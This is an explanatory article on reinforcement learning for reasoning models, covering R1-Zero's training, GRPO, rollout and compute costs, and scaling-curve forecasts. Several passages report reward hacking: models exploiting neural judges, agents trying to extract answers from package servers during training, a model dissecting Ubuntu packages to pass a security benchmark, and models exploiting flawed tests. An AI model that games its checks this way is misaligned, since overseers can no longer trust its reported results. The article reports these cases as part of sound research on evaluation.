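# Scaling, Cost and Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models

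## How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. Given a hard equation, it may write pages of algebra, find a mistake and start over before giving a number. "Reasoning" refers to these written steps, and Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, cautions against taking the name to mean that such models reason the way people do. OpenAI's o1 made the approach popular in September 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model, R1, and described how it had trained it. Newer models have since overtaken R1, but its training method is still the usual starting point for explaining how reasoning models are trained.

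The training is expensive and its returns are hard to predict, and the tests used to measure its effect can give inflated scores. These problems result from how the training works.

### From base model to R1

Training starts with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. DeepSeek pretrained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Given a maths problem, a base model can write something that looks like a solution and is occasionally correct. Reinforcement learning makes correct solutions more common. The model attempts a problem, each attempt is scored, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check of the result, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

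DeepSeek described two models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For one of them, R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on worked examples. Over 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although it was not rewarded for length, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. However, R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to follow.

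R1 went through more stages of training than R1-Zero. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, made by cleaning up R1-Zero's correct solutions. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from the resulting model, added about 200,000 on other subjects, fine-tuned again, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. The AIME score fell to 59.0% after the first fine-tuning, recovered to 74.0% with reinforcement learning, and ended at 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero's. The later stages mostly improved the model's ability to follow instructions and write answers that people like.

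DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The AIME curve therefore does not show how much of R1-Zero's improvement was new skill and how much drew on what the base model had already learned.

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by 2026 developers had moved to training many specialist models and merging them into one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes a final stage in which a single model learns from more than 40 teachers. These pipelines still rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and the training loop is recognisably the one that produced R1-Zero.

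### One training step

Each step of the R1-Zero run began with 32 problems. The current model attempted each one 16 times, for 512 attempts in all. A complete attempt, including the reasoning and any tool use, is called a rollout. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so rollouts of the same problem differ and often reach different answers. DeepSeek capped each rollout at 32,768 tokens and doubled the cap after step 8,200.

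Next, a verifier, which is a program or model that assigns scores, scored every rollout. R1-Zero's verifier was a set of fixed rules. In mathematics, it gave 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. In programming, it ran the code against test cases. A second reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between the designated tags. Neither reward assessed the reasoning itself, as Raschka points out, so a rollout that reached the right answer through bad algebra received the same score as one with a correct derivation. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. It also chose not to use a neural network to score reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit such networks in long training runs.

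An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model acts, and the verifier. For a maths problem, the environment is little more than a question and an answer key. For a coding agent, it includes an isolated computer where the model runs commands and edits files, and a test suite that grades the outcome.

The training program then converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than expected. It adjusts the model's weights to make tokens from rollouts with positive advantages more probable and tokens from rollouts with negative advantages less probable. A clipping rule limits the incentive to change any token's probability too far at once, and another term penalizes divergence from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps. The loop then repeats with the updated model and the next problems.

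To save time, DeepSeek departed from this procedure by generating 8,192 rollouts at once and splitting them into 16 batches of 512. The last update in each round therefore trained on text the model had written 15 updates earlier.

### How GRPO computes the advantage

"Better than expected" needs a definition of what to expect. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict it, usually one about as large as the model itself. That costs memory and computation, and the prediction is difficult anyway, because a reasoning model may throw out its first half-page and start again. DeepSeek used its own alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each rollout against the other rollouts on the same problem:

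advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, for the successful rollout and −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58, for each failure. Before rounding, the four values sum to zero because the mean has been subtracted from each reward.

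These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of rollouts. The sample standard deviation, which divides by one fewer, gives 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect the estimate. Under either convention, a rarer success gets a larger advantage. With the first, one success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of about 3.87, while each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including tokens in mistaken steps.

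Now suppose all four rewards are 0. The mean is also 0, so no reward differs from it and every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is 0 too, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Four successes also give advantages of 0. In either case, the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, even though it took as much GPU time as any other. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call such groups degenerate. Training systems commonly filter them out, but only after generating them.

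On hard problems this happens most of the time. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that 16 independent rollouts all fail is 0.99 to the 16th power, about 85%. The same arithmetic for other success rates:

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Groups of 16 with only failures | Groups of 16 with only successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 85% | almost none |
| 5% | 44% | almost none |
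| 25% | 1% | almost none |
| 50% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | almost none | 44% |
| 99% | almost none | 85% |

If a step contained only problems that the model solves 1% of the time, about 27 of R1-Zero's 32 groups would be wasted because every rollout in them would fail. Bigger groups help, but slowly. At that success rate, a group needs 69 rollouts to have an even chance of at least one success. The method therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds sometimes and on a supply of problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for it. As the model improves, problems move down the table, and developers have to find harder ones.

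### Generating and updating

Generating rollouts usually takes up most of the time in a training step. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and more than 90% of step time. They measured 49% to 58% in their own tests, which had shorter responses.

Generating text and updating the model place different demands on a GPU. A model generates one token at a time, and the GPU must fetch the model's weights from memory for each token, so memory speed limits how fast it can generate. An update processes whole finished texts in parallel, so its speed depends much more on how fast the GPU does arithmetic. Developers use different software for the two jobs and often different machines. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, assigned some of their GPUs to generation and the rest to training, and the training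 GPUs sent updated weights back to the generators.

Rollouts vary widely in length, and if the update needs the complete batch, it must wait for the slowest one. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports timings for runs on eight GPUs in which the longest rollout of each step was at or near the 16,000-token limit throughout training. At 102 tokens per second, a rollout of that length takes 157 seconds. A 4,000-token rollout started at the same time and generated at the same speed would finish in 39 seconds, leaving its place on the GPU empty for almost two minutes unless other work was waiting. More hardware does not help much, because each rollout must still be generated one token at a time. *DORA* (2026), which describes a training system designed around this problem, also states that extra compute cannot remove the delay caused by the longest rollouts.

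Agent tasks make the longest rollouts even longer. A Microsoft AI chart that Lambert reproduces covers a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median rollout took 2 minutes for instruction following, 7 for mathematics and science, and 93 for software engineering, where a typical rollout had 249 turns.

One way to avoid waiting is to generate text and train the model asynchronously. In the asynchronous mode of RadixArk's training system, *Miles v0.1* (2026), the generators keep writing while the trainer takes whichever groups have finished. Some of the text then comes from an older version of the model, and the update has to correct for that or discard the text. *WAR* (2026) defends the synchronous arrangement because it keeps training stable and makes runs easier to debug and reproduce.

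Generation and training can share the same GPUs. DeepSeek's system for R1 moved each phase's model out of GPU memory to make room for the next phase. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek still alternates between generation and training on the same GPUs, but it can now freeze unfinished rollouts at any token and resume them after the update.

### Scores, and two ways to pay for them

The basic score for a reasoning model is pass@1, the share of problems it solves in one attempt. Because a single attempt is noisy, evaluators usually average several. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per problem on AIME, so a problem the model solved in 16 of them counted as 25%. Pass@k is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If each problem has a 1% chance of success per attempt, pass@1 is 1% and pass@16 is about 15%. The distinction matters because training can raise pass@1 greatly just by making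 rare successes common, without enabling the model to solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

Test scores can be misleading if a model's training data contains the test questions, their answers or near copies of either, a problem called contamination. For example, a model whose pretraining included a web page with the AIME 2024 solutions could score well on that test from memory. DeepSeek deleted training texts that shared a ten-token sequence with its test questions or their solutions, about six million of them in mathematics alone, but acknowledged that this filter would miss paraphrased questions.

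Reward hacking means getting a high score from the verifier without doing the task as intended. For example, when DeepSeek trained a model against a neural judge of helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces programming problems got worse.

To raise a model's score, a developer can use more RL compute or more inference compute. RL compute is used once, during training, to generate rollouts and update the model. DeepSeek used about 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Inference compute is used each time the model answers a question, so the total grows with the number of questions. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, raising the model's effort setting from 25 to 100 with the weights held fixed increased average pass@1 on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, using roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens.

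The effect of training is hard to separate from the effect of longer answers. R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the length cap. Reinforcement learning had made the model more accurate but also more expensive to run. If a comparison reports only accuracy, readers may attribute the whole gain to training, including the part that came from longer answers.

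The verifier affects both the cost of training and the evaluation of the model. R1-Zero's training run required grading about 5.3 million rollouts, which would have been too expensive with human graders. A program could grade them by matching the final answer or running tests. Benchmarks in mathematics and programming use the same two checks for the same reason. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 problems from their training dataset and tracked progress by the pass rate on them. This is a sensible way to see whether a run is on course, but a verifier that accepts wrong answers would raise both the training reward and the test score.

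DeepSeek has seen this problem in both training and evaluation. While training V4.1-Flash, it caught agents trying to extract answers from the servers that supply software packages. For its coding tests, it restricted internet access and removed the projects' version histories, but it still observed a model taking apart core Ubuntu Linux packages to find the vulnerabilities it needed for one security benchmark. More RL compute makes a model better at whatever the check rewards, and a benchmark with the same weakness will count the result as progress.

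## What labs have disclosed about the cost of training runs

AI companies publish little about what they spend on reinforcement learning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in December 2026 that labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The available figures come from research papers, launch presentations, stock-market filings and outside estimates. Some cover one training run, while others cover a company's whole research effort. They are given in GPU-hours, dollars, percentages or FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers).

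### Early budgets and charts

DeepSeek gave the fullest account. It trained R1-Zero for about 100,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the base model's pretraining compute, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek calculated costs of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 and $10,000 for creating fine-tuning data, or $294,000 in all. The total excludes salaries, unsuccessful experiments and the base model's pretraining, which would cost about $5.3 million at the same price.

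MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported in June 2025 that reinforcement learning for its M1 model used 512 H800 GPUs for three weeks, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, two and a half times R1-Zero's total. These figures also cover one stage of training, on top of a base model that MiniMax already had.

OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published ratios instead. OpenAI reported that o3 used more than ten times as much RL compute as o1, and Khatri and colleagues cite a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL compute equaled pretraining compute. A multiple of an earlier model's RL compute is hard to interpret without knowing how much that model used. For example, R1-Zero's RL compute was 3.75% of its pretraining compute, so ten times as much would still be only 37.5%.

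Later data support the idea that most of what changed between OpenAI's models happened after pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, and it does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In OpenAI's figures, the loss is about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's index of many benchmarks rose from 127 to 142.5 to 149 over the same three models. These numbers do not measure the cost of the extra training, and part of the rise may come from longer answers.

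It is unclear how typical xAI's spending was at the time. In June 2025, a month before the Grok 4 launch, Patel and AJ (2025) wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that labs were generally spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. More recent estimates from SemiAnalysis, the chip-industry research firm that published the piece, show a very different balance.

### Shares of a growing total

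Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis chart of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of the total, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are estimates. Post-training includes reinforcement learning but also other work, such as fine-tuning on written examples. Because the chart combines the two companies, one could be well above 55% and the other well below.

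Spending on pretraining can rise even as its share falls. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If both grew at the lower rate, the total would be about 20 times as large after eleven quarters. Pretraining would have roughly doubled even though its share dropped by nine tenths, and post-training would have grown more than 200-fold. This calculation is rough because the estimates are in dollars, and a dollar buys more computation each year, but it makes it unlikely that the labs have cut back on pretraining.

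Anthropic's own figures are firmer but use different categories. Its IPO filing lists $8.9 billion in compute costs for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. By You's figures, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The filing is consistent with the SemiAnalysis chart, which leaves 38% for serving customers and everything else at the end of 2026, but it can't confirm the 55% because its research total combines pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments.

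Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that the public should be able to track compute allocation, and includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation for 13 to 20 July. Safety work took about 6% of its research compute and AI-driven research and development about 12%, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% does not measure its total safety effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Neither percentage isolates reinforcement learning, and a single week can be unrepresentative if a large run starts or ends in it.

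### Most Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The LessWrong user backslashN adds in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that many of the models used "considerably less", and that Anthropic clarified on Twitter that the total includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

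In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that, because of the word "most", the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov's own calculations use 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5, which is a guess. A ceiling on total compute also doesn't show how much of it was used for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic had a policy reason to publish the figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for their frontier-model duties at 10^26 FLOP, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10^25. McCandlish argued that the higher threshold can miss capable models. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though IT之家 notes that the company has no access to their training data.

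Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms. Even so, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning consume enormous amounts of it, according to 机器之心.

### How a large share fits with modest runs

At first sight, the 10^26 ceiling sits oddly beside a research bill of billions of dollars. A conversion from FLOP to dollars helps. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

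cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. An H800 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25% utilization, 10^26 FLOP takes about 112 million GPU-hours, which costs about $225 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Denain and Wu's ranges for pretraining, 15% to 35% utilization and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, give a cost of $120 million to $560 million.

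At the middle figure, half of Anthropic's bill for the first six months of 2026 would pay for about 20 such runs. This comparison is rough because Anthropic also rents chips from Google and Amazon, and prices have changed. Such a run also looks small relative to the company's hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of a million or more H100s at the end of 2025. A million H100s at 25% utilization would perform 10^26 FLOP in less than five days.

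Most of the remaining research compute goes to work that never appears in a released model's total. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final training runs, including their post-training, with all research compute spending at three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share going to final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
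| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, come from their listing documents, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs. Much of the uncertainty in the MiniMax estimate comes from one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, the estimated share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%.

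MiniMax reported that M1's reinforcement learning cost $534,700, about 0.4% of the company's research compute spending over the year in which M1 came out. That price is a guide to the cost of repeating the run, but matching the company's research would cost something closer to the full year's spending.

Reinforcement learning also takes more GPU time than its FLOP count suggests, because generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in the appendix, so these figures are rough. If a model's FLOP were split equally between pretraining at 25% utilization and reinforcement learning at 10%, reinforcement learning would take about 71% of the GPU time. At the same utilization rates, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which took 3.75% as much GPU time as pretraining,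 would have used only about 1.5% as many FLOP. Reinforcement learning's share of training can therefore look quite different in a chart of how labs use their chips than in a statement about FLOP per model.

Current training methods widen the gap further. A lab that trains dozens of specialist models and merges them could report only the merged model's FLOP, leaving out the compute used to train the specialists.

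This explanation relies on data that may be out of date. OpenAI's 9.6% is for 2024, when post-training was still a small part of the SemiAnalysis chart, and neither Chinese company's figures extend into 2026. If labs have since put much more compute into the reinforcement learning of released models, final runs may now take a larger share. Anthropic's ceiling is evidence against a very large share, at least for most of its models.

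### What a rollout costs

A rollout can be anything from a short answer to hours of work on a computer. The full Microsoft AI chart in Lambert's slides covers eight types of task:

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
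| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A competitive programming rollout takes 34 minutes with no tool calls, so long reasoning alone can make a rollout slow. Software engineering rollouts consist of many short turns, averaging about 22 seconds each, with pauses between them while commands or test suites run.

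These elapsed times limit how quickly training can proceed, though they do not translate directly into GPU-hours. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates came from 650 rounds of generation. If each round lasted 7 minutes, generation would take a little over three days. At 93 minutes a round, it would take six weeks, assuming no rollout runs longer than the median.

Longer rollouts also use more memory. A model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token, and this cache grows with the text. If a GPU has room for a million cached tokens, it can work on 100 rollouts of 10,000 tokens at once, but only 10 rollouts of 100,000. With fewer rollouts in progress, the GPU generates fewer tokens each time it fetches the model's weights, so each token is more expensive.

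Lambert thinks that rollouts with a median duration of an hour or more probably run to millions of tokens. At 102 tokens per second, the speed in the eight-GPU runs described earlier, 93 minutes of continuous generation would produce about 570,000 tokens. The total would reach millions only if the model generated tokens faster or if the count included the files, web pages and command output it reads.

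Tool calls need their own hardware because most environments run on CPU-only servers, as Patel and AJ point out. A developer therefore has to operate these servers alongside the GPU machines and keep the connection between them fast. An agent that learns to use a computer needs a virtual machine and a browser that stay up for hours. It also runs into captchas and anti-bot scripts, which appear irregularly and are tedious to debug. If a machine crashes near the end of a rollout and the developer has not saved its state, the GPU time already used for that rollout is lost.

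Grading adds to the cost of a run. Comparing a number with an answer key costs almost nothing, but for work that no simple program can check, such as an essay or a medical consultation, developers have another language model grade the result against a written rubric. Lambert says modern environments rely heavily on such graders. A grader has to read at least the final product and perhaps the whole transcript. Reading costs less per token than writing, but the total cost grows with the number of rollouts.

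Monitoring is a newer expense. According to Lambert, after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring its models' reasoning at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. If a lab monitored every rollout at that rate, it would add a fifth to the compute needed to generate them. The figure does not show what fraction of OpenAI's training is monitored.

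The published budgets don't list any of these items separately. R1-Zero's run had little need for them, so its cost of roughly 4 cents per rollout is a poor guide to what a lab pays to train a coding agent.

### What labs pay for environments

The cost of training also includes building the environments that supply the tasks. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That figure is not a confirmed expense and doesn't include a price per environment. Anthropic now runs thousands of environments internally, according to 机器之心. Their cost is easy to overlook because much of it goes to people and outside suppliers, which GPU-hour counts leave out.

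According to Patel and AJ, labs pay people with science doctorates to write questions hard enough to challenge current models, and to write rubrics for the models that grade the answers. Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake supply many of these workers. OpenAI enlisted more than 260 physicians for a health benchmark that uses the same kind of rubric.

Compute is part of the cost of a training task. For one stage of training its Qwen3 model, the Chinese company Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs. Each pair had to be new to the model and as difficult as possible while still within its reach, and together the pairs had to cover a broad range of subjects. To find out whether a problem is suitably difficult, a developer has to let the model try it repeatedly, which uses GPU time even if the problem is then rejected. Alibaba then ran another stage across more than 20 domains but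 did not publish the number of examples, which Patel and AJ infer was much larger.

Buying cheaper environments can shift the cost to rollouts, because engineers often discover a flaw in the tests only after paying for rollouts in which the model exploited it.

### Whether open research can keep up

In a talk at Cornell University in November 2026, Lambert argued that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach of researchers without large budgets, much as pretraining had by early 2023. Lambert runs Trillium Labs and has spent years on open post-training projects, so he has both experience with such work and a stake in its funding.

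The price of a single run is only part of the cost. A full pipeline now involves many specialist models, long agent tasks, graders and monitoring, and Patel and AJ say reinforcement learning takes considerably larger engineering teams than pretraining. Finding out which methods work is also expensive. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their study, and they warn that reliance on large-scale experiments sidelines most academics.

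Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

The best counterargument is that if most research spending goes on finding out what works, latecomers can avoid much of that spending by learning the answers from papers, rumours or the outputs of frontier labs' models. Denain and Wu reasoned that such companies would devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's, does not clearly fit. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error margins are wide.

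Cheap imitation would address only part of Lambert's worry. It can produce a good open model without adding to public knowledge of how to train one, and Lambert also complains that the published literature on post-training has large gaps. A well-funded university group could still rent the GPU time for a run like R1-Zero's, but it would learn about single-turn problems with answers that a program can check, while labs put a growing share of their effort into agents that work for an hour or more. Lambert thinks the access problem can be solved with a lot of funding and commitment.

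## Experiments on predicting gains from more compute

A lab that can't predict the result of a training run has to complete the run to find out. Suppose it has ten candidate methods and plans a final run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Testing every method at full length would take a million GPU-hours. Testing each for 4,000 GPU-hours would take only 40,000 in total, but the best method at that point may not be the best after a full run.

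In pretraining, developers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small runs, to predict the loss of larger ones. Reinforcement learning had no accepted equivalent in 2025, when Khatri and colleagues called it "more art than science". Large labs were already working on the problem. Lambert's newsletter post *How to scale RL* (Interconnects, 2025) describes forecasting the learning curve as a poorly kept secret that academics found hard to copy because they lacked stable training software and the compute for experiments.

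### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri and colleagues published their forecasting method in October 2025, together with a training recipe called ScaleRL. A recipe here means the full set of choices about the algorithm and its settings. To compare recipes, they fitted the same kind of curve to each run:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the model's pass rate on held-out problems at that point. The other four quantities describe the run:

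- R0 is the pass rate before reinforcement learning.
- A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the run approaches as compute grows without limit.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets the steepness. With a higher B, the model makes most of its gain over a narrower range of compute.

A therefore describes how high a recipe's performance can go, and Cmid and B describe how fast it gets there. The curve is called a sigmoid because it is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

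Suppose, for example, that R0 is 0.30, A is 0.61 and B is 1. The total possible gain, A − R0, is then 0.31.

| Compute used | Share of the gain | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cmid | 50% | 0.455 |
| 9 × Cmid | 90% | 0.579 |
| 99 × Cmid | 99% | 0.607 |

Going from 90% to 99% of the gain takes 11 times as much compute and adds less than three percentage points. A steeper curve requires a smaller increase in compute. At a B of 1.92, the value fitted to ScaleRL's standard run, the same step takes about 3.5 times as much compute.

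Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which in this setting would be R(C) = A − D/C^B, with D a constant. At high compute the power law and the sigmoid behave almost identically, but they can give very different predictions when fitted to the earlier part of a run. Khatri and colleagues tried both on their longest run, whose pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The power law fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave an asymptote of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead lowered the power law's asymptote to 0.74. The sigmoid gave an asymptote of 0.645 in both cases.

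### The test at 100,000 GPU-hours

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. In the standard setup, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per update, or 768 rollouts. Each run used 80 Nvidia GB200 chips, 64 to generate rollouts and 16 to update the model. Every 100 updates, Khatri and colleagues measured the average pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because the score rises quickly at first before settling into the S shape. To see how much the results vary by chance, they trained three times with the same recipe. The fitted asymptotes differed only slightly, and the researchers adopted an error margin of 0.02 on that basis.

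For the longest run, the researchers raised the batch to 2,048 rollouts. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then trained to 100,000, and the new measurements fell close to the extrapolated curve. They repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that activates only part of its network for each token, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and checking it at 45,000. The agreement was again good. Scout's fitted curve had an asymptote of 0.710, and the model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using one sixth as much RL compute.

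These are real predictions, but they were easier to get right than the length of the 100,000 GPU-hour run suggests. For that run, the fitted Cmid was 10,909 GPU-hours and B was 1.70. With those values, the formula gives 93% of the model's total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The predicted improvement over the second half was therefore at most about three percentage points, whatever the starting score, and the error margin on the asymptote is two points. A guess that the score would rise slightly would also have been nearly right. For Scout, the check covered the range from 90% to 98% of the gain. Interconnects notes that this shape is typical, and that a model often makes around 80% of its improvement in the first few steps.

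More usefully, the sigmoid showed how close the run was to levelling off, which the power law got badly wrong. But a forecast that needs half of a run can save only the other half of the compute. Choosing among recipes in short runs saves more. Khatri and colleagues tested individual design choices for about 4,000 GPU-hours each, tested recipes that combined them for 16,000, and ran only the best recipe to 100,000.

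### Why an early leader can lose

A recipe with a low Cmid and a low asymptote improves quickly and then stalls. A slower recipe with a higher asymptote will be behind for a while and eventually overtake it. Batch size gives an example. With 768 rollouts per update, the fitted asymptote was 0.610 and Cmid was 2,542 GPU-hours. With 2,048, the asymptote rose to 0.645 but Cmid more than quadrupled. The table applies both sets of fitted values to an assumed starting pass rate of 0.30:

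| GPU-hours | 768 rollouts per update | 2,048 rollouts per update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.544 | 0.372 |
| 10,000 | 0.589 | 0.460 |
| 20,000 | 0.604 | 0.554 |
| 40,000 | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.637 |

At 10,000 GPU-hours, the smaller batch is ahead by 13 points, so a developer who compared the two batch sizes at that point would probably drop the larger one. The larger batch catches up at about 38,000 GPU-hours. Allowing longer answers involves the same trade-off. Raising the limit on generated text from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens lifted the asymptote from 0.610 to 0.645 and moved Cmid to 11,272 GPU-hours.

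The table also shows that forecasting is hardest early in a run. At 10,000 GPU-hours, the larger-batch run has not yet reached its midpoint, so the measurements contain little information about where it will level off. Developers need the forecast most at this stage, because stopping a bad run would still save a lot of money.

Khatri and colleagues also rebuilt the published DAPO recipe and recipes from DeepSeek, Mistral and MiniMax, and trained the same model with each. ScaleRL had the highest asymptote, at 0.61. The team concluded on a conference slide that training for longer cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

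Khatri and colleagues ranked only their own versions of these recipes, tested on one fairly small model. Their version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, whereas DeepSeek's own run lasted 10,400 updates.

The largest single improvement came from computing the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic. The software that generates text and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update uses the ratio of those probabilities, so rounding errors can distort the update. MiniMax had found that the mismatch was worst in the last layer and had switched that layer to 32-bit arithmetic. When Khatri and colleagues made this change to their baseline recipe, the fitted asymptote rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

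That gain depended on the rest of the recipe. Removing the 32-bit arithmetic from the finished ScaleRL recipe barely changed the smaller model's asymptote, although Scout did benefit from the extra precision. Removing most other components, one at a time, also left the asymptote within the error margin and mainly made training less efficient. The 0.52 and 0.61 are also extrapolations from short runs, since the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours and the higher-precision version lasted about 6,000.

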